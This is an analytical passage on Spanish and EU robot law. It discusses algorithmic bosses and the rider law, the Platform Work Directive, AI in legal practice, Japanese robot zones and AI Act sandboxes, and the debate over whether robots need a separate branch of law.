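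The law has not moved towards Marchant's view. No EU country lets people marry robots, and in 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid people from marrying them.

### The algorithmic boss, and the lawyers

Barrio Andrés counts the replacement of workers by robots among the most urgent problems for robot law. The fourth chapter of the 2016 book also covers people who keep their jobs but get a machine as their manager. The legal question is whether a virtual boss that runs on algorithms may hire, assess and dismiss employees. The example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks such as checking photographs of clothes. López Jiménez writes that an algorithm ranks candidates and adjusts their pay, but this overstates how much the site acts as a boss, because customers set the price and workers pick their tasks. Food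 delivery apps, which assign orders and rate the riders, are a better example. The review doesn't answer the legal question and only remarks that automation is unstoppable.

Spain's "rider law" of 2021 gave a partial answer. It presumes that delivery riders are employees when a platform directs their work through an algorithm. It also gives works councils in every sector the right to know the parameters and rules of any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or dismissal. The law therefore accepts that an algorithm may be used to manage workers, and treats the company behind it as the employer. Compliance was slow. Glovo, one of the largest delivery platforms in Spain, announced only in December 2024 that it would move its riders onto employment contracts.

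The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further on dismissal. A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract, and the platform must give written reasons. Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional state. Algorithms may still allocate tasks and assess performance, but people must oversee those systems, and workers can ask for a human review of important decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Outside platform work, EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, with exceptions such as decisions necessary for a contract.

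Formally, then, platforms may use an algorithm to assess workers but not to dismiss them. But a human can approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber shut some drivers out of its app. A manager who has two minutes for each case and sees only the algorithm's score is not really making the decision.

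Spanish dismissal law may protect employees from algorithmic dismissal better than a general demand for human involvement. An employer that dismisses someone for misconduct must set out the facts in a letter, and since a Supreme Court judgment of November 2024 it must normally give the worker a chance to respond first. An employer that can cite only a low score from an algorithm is likely to lose in court, because the score is not a fact about the worker's conduct. A carefully designed algorithm might still be fairer than a manager with favourites, but the employer would have to be able to explain what the algorithm had found.

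Sánchez del Campo predicts that his profession will change more in two decades than in the previous two centuries. The forecast runs to about 2036, so roughly half the time has gone. New software would have to change a great deal to match the earlier changes. In 1816 Spain still had the Inquisition and had no civil code, and women could not practise law until the twentieth century.

Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers who said their offices used AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Those figures predate the far more capable models of 2026, so they probably understate current use by a wide margin. But the surveys don't measure whether the job itself has changed, because a lawyer who drafts a contract in an hour instead of a day is still doing a lawyer's job.

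Changes in who, or what, does legal work are better evidence for the forecast. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to guide small businesses through recovering unpaid debts, with human solicitors accountable for the results. But one small firm is little evidence of two centuries' worth of change. Spanish courts, meanwhile, still hold lawyers to an old standard. In 2024 the Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer whose appeal contained nineteen quotations from judgments that did not exist. The lawyer blamed a badly configured database, and the court replied that the lawyer was responsible for checking the text, whatever had produced it.

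The forecast looks more plausible in 2026 than it probably did in 2016, mainly because AI can now do much of the research and drafting that firms used to give to junior lawyers. But it has not come true yet. In most Spanish civil cases a client still needs a human lawyer to sign the claim, and if legislators keep that requirement, much of the profession could look familiar in 2036.

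## How to make rules for robots, and the Spanish debate

In chapters eleven and twelve of his book, Sánchez del Campo turns from particular machines to the legislators who have to make rules for them. According to López Jiménez, the premise is that technology is always ahead of the law. When the first Ford cars appeared on American roads, no legislator could have imagined the self-driving cars that legislators now have to regulate.

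This is true, but the lack of foresight did little harm. Courts decided most early car accidents under ordinary negligence law, which nobody had designed for cars, and legislators added driving licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance as problems became clear. The EU's AI Act is mixed evidence for the premise. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the following year, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. But the Act was also passed before the technical standards that companies need to comply with it were ready, which is partly why the EU has postponed its main duties on high-risk systems.

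One remedy in the book is to hold more open forums where experts make suggestions for legislators to consider. The EU and Spain have since held many. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts, which published ethics guidelines for AI in April 2019, and the Spanish government consulted the public on a charter of digital rights in 2020. How much a forum helps depends on who is in it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's group, complained that it included only four ethicists and had watered down the "red lines" he helped to draft. When experts disagree, as they did over the electronic person, legislators still have to choose between them.

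### Test zones and sandboxes

The other remedy is the test zone, where firms could try robots without special permits. López Jiménez says Sánchez del Campo takes this idea from Erica Palmerini, with Japan and South Korea as the models. Palmerini, a law professor at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, coordinated RoboLaw, the EU-funded project on regulating robotics.

Japan's zones began with a 2002 law that let local governments apply for exemptions from national rules. In 2003 the government approved a robot zone in Fukuoka, where engineers from Waseda University tested walking robots on public streets. Traffic law had no category for a machine that was neither a vehicle nor a pedestrian, but the zone let the engineers legally test theirs outside. From 2011, organisers in the city of Tsukuba tested Segways and similar devices on pavements, although the devices did not meet the safety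 standards for road vehicles.

The zones were stricter than the book's description suggests. Testers still needed police permission to use the road, and in Tsukuba they had to post safety staff. The government extended the Tsukuba exemption to the rest of the country in 2015, and since April 2023 a general law has let delivery robots use pavements at up to 6 km/h once the operator has notified the authorities. This history is probably the best argument for test zones, because it shows that a legislature can try an exemption in one city and see whether anyone gets hurt before writing a rule for the whole country.

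RoboLaw's guidelines of September 2014 recommended against a single set of rules for all robots. Palmerini and her colleagues examined driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots separately, asking whether existing law protected people and gave companies sensible incentives. They worried that fear of lawsuits might keep driverless cars off the road even if they were safer than human drivers, and considered having insurance cover more of the cost. For surgical robots, they stressed training surgeons and recording what the machine did. They regarded robots as objects but accepted that a legislature might someday have practical reasons to give some of them legal personality.

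Spain and the EU have since created regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new technology under a regulator's supervision. Spain's Royal Decree 817/2023 set one up for AI in November 2023, before the AI Act was law. The Act requires every member state to have at least one. These schemes differ a lot from the Japanese zones.

| | Japanese robot zones | Spain's 2023 decree | AI Act sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
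| Who may enter | Organisers of an approved trial in the zone | Firms established in Spain that provide high-risk or general-purpose AI, and organisations that use it | Firms that provide or plan to provide an AI system, alone or with an organisation that will use it |
| What the authorities relax | Particular traffic and vehicle rules | Very little; participants practise complying with the AI Act and get official guidance | Fines under the Act, for firms that follow the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith; also some limits on reusing personal data |
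| Who is liable for harm | Whoever is liable under ordinary law | The participants | The participants, under ordinary law |

In a Japanese-style zone, the maker of the Madrid delivery robot could test among real pedestrians whether the robot would learn to brake late. An AI sandbox would give the maker advice on how to document and reduce that risk, but no right to use the pavement. The Spanish law closest to the book's proposal is the Sustainable Mobility Law of 2025, which provides for a controlled testing space for new kinds of transport.

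Liability is the same in all three columns. If the robot broke someone's hip during a trial, that person would have the same claims as anyone else, which seems right, since passers-by did not volunteer for the experiment. But this means a sandbox does not reduce liability, the cost that worries a small company most. Compulsory insurance for every trial would help both the company and anyone its robot injures.

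The Spanish government chose only twelve high-risk systems for its scheme in 2025, and the country's AI supervisory agency later published practical guides to complying with the Act. The decree was to last at most thirty-six months, until November 2026. The AI Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, but an amending package agreed in 2026 moved this deadline to 2027. The same package postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a machine. Companies therefore have more time to practise complying, but many countries still have no sandbox for them to use.

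### Does Spain need a separate robot law?

Spanish lawyers disagree about whether robots should have their own branch of law. Moisés Barrio Andrés, a lawyer at the Council of State, which advises the Spanish government on draft legislation, argues that they should. In *Derecho de los Robots* (2018), a collective volume he edited, he gives three reasons: robots have bodies, they behave unpredictably, and they affect society. He develops the case in *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (2018), arguing that a robot, unlike software on its own, can physically injure people and break things, and that one that keeps learning can reach solutions no human foresaw. He compares robot law to labour law and environmental law, which also began as new subjects.

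His reasons resemble those the American scholar Ryan Calo gave in 2015 for treating robotics as a distinct legal subject. The 2016 book's chapter on criminal law also draws on Calo, so the two Spanish lawyers were reading some of the same work.

Barrio Andrés also counts AI systems without bodies as robots, including voice assistants such as Siri, and he expects the two categories to merge. But if robot law covers Siri, having a body cannot be what sets the field apart. Unpredictability is a better reason for a separate field, although the law already deals with unpredictable animals, and the EU has covered machines that learn after sale by changing its general rules on defective products. Social impact is a weak reason, because few people want a law of smartphones, which have changed society at least as much as robots have.

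The comparison with labour law suggests a stricter test. Labour law became separate because contract law assumed that the parties could bargain as equals, which factory workers and owners could not. Robot law would therefore need to show that some basic assumption of general law fails for robots and that changes to general law cannot fix it. Environmental law is perhaps the more helpful comparison for Barrio Andrés. It relies on permits and inspectors because pollution often harms many people slightly, and few of them will sue. The AI Act similarly imposes duties that apply before anyone is hurt. But it covers AI whether or not there is a robot, while a separate EU regulation covers the safety of machinery.

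Several specialists in the same volume take the opposing view and prefer to work within their own fields, even though the book was written to establish robot law. According to Caballero Trenado (2019), in *Reseña*, Juan Gómez-Riesco argues that it does not seem easy to recognise robots as persons at present, so an existing system of damages law should cover the harm they cause. Elena Domínguez, similarly cautious about criminal law, wants civil and administrative legislation to come first and any later reform of the Criminal Code to be minimal. Mario Segura Alastrué warns that a special tax on robots would tax capital twice. Roberto García Portero, however, wants a separate framework for healthcare robots, with its own liability rules and controls on their algorithms.

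Labour law has also managed so far by adapting existing rules. Spain dealt with algorithmic management of delivery riders by amending its general employment statute. The US Supreme Court likewise applied an existing rule to new technology in *Riley v. California* (2014), which the twelfth chapter of the 2016 book quotes. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take the smartphone for a part of human anatomy, and the Court held under a constitutional amendment from 1791 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

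Adapting old rules creates uncertainty, however. Until a court or legislature settles how a rule applies to robots, companies don't know what they owe and victims don't know whether it is worth suing. Botello Hermoso, a civil law professor in Seville, suggests a middle course in the title of his chapter in *Nuevas tecnologías y responsabilidad civil*, where he asks why Spain should not have a law on keeping and using robots. The wording resembles that of Spain's 1999 statute on keeping potentially dangerous animals, which requires owners to have a licence and insurance. A similar statute for robots could answer practical questions without creating a new legal discipline.

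The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Barrio Andrés proposes a robot law that would adapt general law and create new rules only as far as necessary. Gómez-Riesco could accept most of that. The remaining dispute is mostly about academic organisation: whether universities should teach the subject as one course, and whether a specialist should be an expert in robots or in liability. In a civil law study, Anguita Ríos still lists the separate branch among the questions to debate, alongside personality, liability and privacy.

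In February 2026, Consuelo Sánchez-Castro Díaz-Guerra gave her inaugural address to the Royal European Academy of Doctors, published as *Derecho de la robótica y los drones* (2026). She calls for a "new legal paradigm" but rejects legal personality for machines. For her the issue is how to share liability among the people and companies involved without diluting it. She proposes an organic law on technological responsibility and transparency, with strict liability along the supply chain, compulsory insurance, transparent algorithms and help for workers whose jobs change.

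Her own examples suggest that the paradigm may not need to be so new. Spain has special rules on where drones may fly and requires insurance for those over 250 grams. But when the Supreme Court had to decide in October 2025 whether police could use a drone to film the shared areas of a housing development, it applied the general rules of criminal procedure on filming suspects in public places. It did not first have to decide whether robot law exists. It accepted the evidence because the police had not used the drone to look inside anyone's home.

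Some details of the address are unreliable. Sánchez-Castro Díaz-Guerra treats a 1994 statute as Spain's current law on defective products, although the 2007 consumer statute replaced it. An organic law is also an odd choice for regulating liability and insurance. It needs an absolute majority in the lower house of parliament, and the constitution reserves it mainly for fundamental rights and a few institutional matters. An ordinary statute would be easier to pass and amend.

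Sánchez del Campo seems to fall between the two camps. He expects legislators to make new rules, and he helps to run a congress on robots and law, so he clearly thinks the subject deserves separate attention. But his book covers liability, crime, work and privacy one at a time, and López Jiménez does not report him calling for a separate branch of law. The title of his blog post of 25 October 2016, which translates as "Criminal law faced with robots", also starts from an existing field. He prefers to try robots out before regulating them, which fits either view.

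### Who read and cited him

Two Spanish authors who write about robot personality cite him. Méndez Serrano cited Replicante Legal in 2024 as an example of a moderate position. Almazán Salazar (2021) lists three of his works in *Personalidad electrónica de los robots*, a short e-book based on her master's dissertation. One is "Aspectos legales de la robótica", a twenty-page chapter in a 2020 book on financial and legal technology published by Tirant lo Blanch. The other two are posts from his blog, which she includes in a supplementary list with newspaper articles and websites.

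The chapter shows that academic editors thought he could explain the subject to other lawyers, and the posts show that a young lawyer found the blog useful enough to record. She did not necessarily adopt his views, and on the main question she went further than he did by proposing electronic personality for robots.

López Jiménez's review appeared in March 2019 in *PAAKAT*, a journal of technology and society at the University of Guadalajara in Mexico. It introduced the book to Latin American readers some years after publication. But López Jiménez worked at a business school in Spain, so the review is weak evidence that Mexican lawyers were reading the book. The podcast interview with Martins shows that someone making a programme for non-experts thought Sánchez del Campo worth an episode. The programme's page lists two other episodes, one with a judge who tries to demystify the courts on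 Twitter and one about consumer arbitration and the excesses of terms and conditions. A popular writer on law fits in well with these, but the page doesn't include audience figures.

Some specialists also seem to have overlooked him. Caballero Trenado calls *Derecho de los Robots* the first monograph of its kind in Spanish, although Sánchez del Campo's book came out two years earlier, in 2016. She may have meant the first academic treatise and not counted his book as one. *Derecho de los Robots* has ten authors, and he is not among them. Barrio Andrés does not cite him in *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho* either, but that paper has only ten footnotes, several of them to Barrio Andrés's own publications.

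Showing that Sánchez del Campo changed a law would require something like a preamble, parliamentary speech or official report that names him, or a provision he was the first to propose. Test zones are the most promising candidate because legislators later adopted something similar, but other people had the idea first and were better placed to promote it. Palmerini and Andrea Bertolini were already writing for a volume that the European Parliament (2014) published to inform its committees. In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the Parliament asked for common criteria for choosing areas where robot experiments would be allowed. Sandboxes came from finance, where the British regulator opened one in 2016 and Spain followed with a law in 2020.

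His other post in Almazán Salazar's list, "Europe wants to regulate robots", is dated 6 March 2017, eighteen days after the Parliament adopted that resolution. In it, he explained to his readers what the legislators had done.
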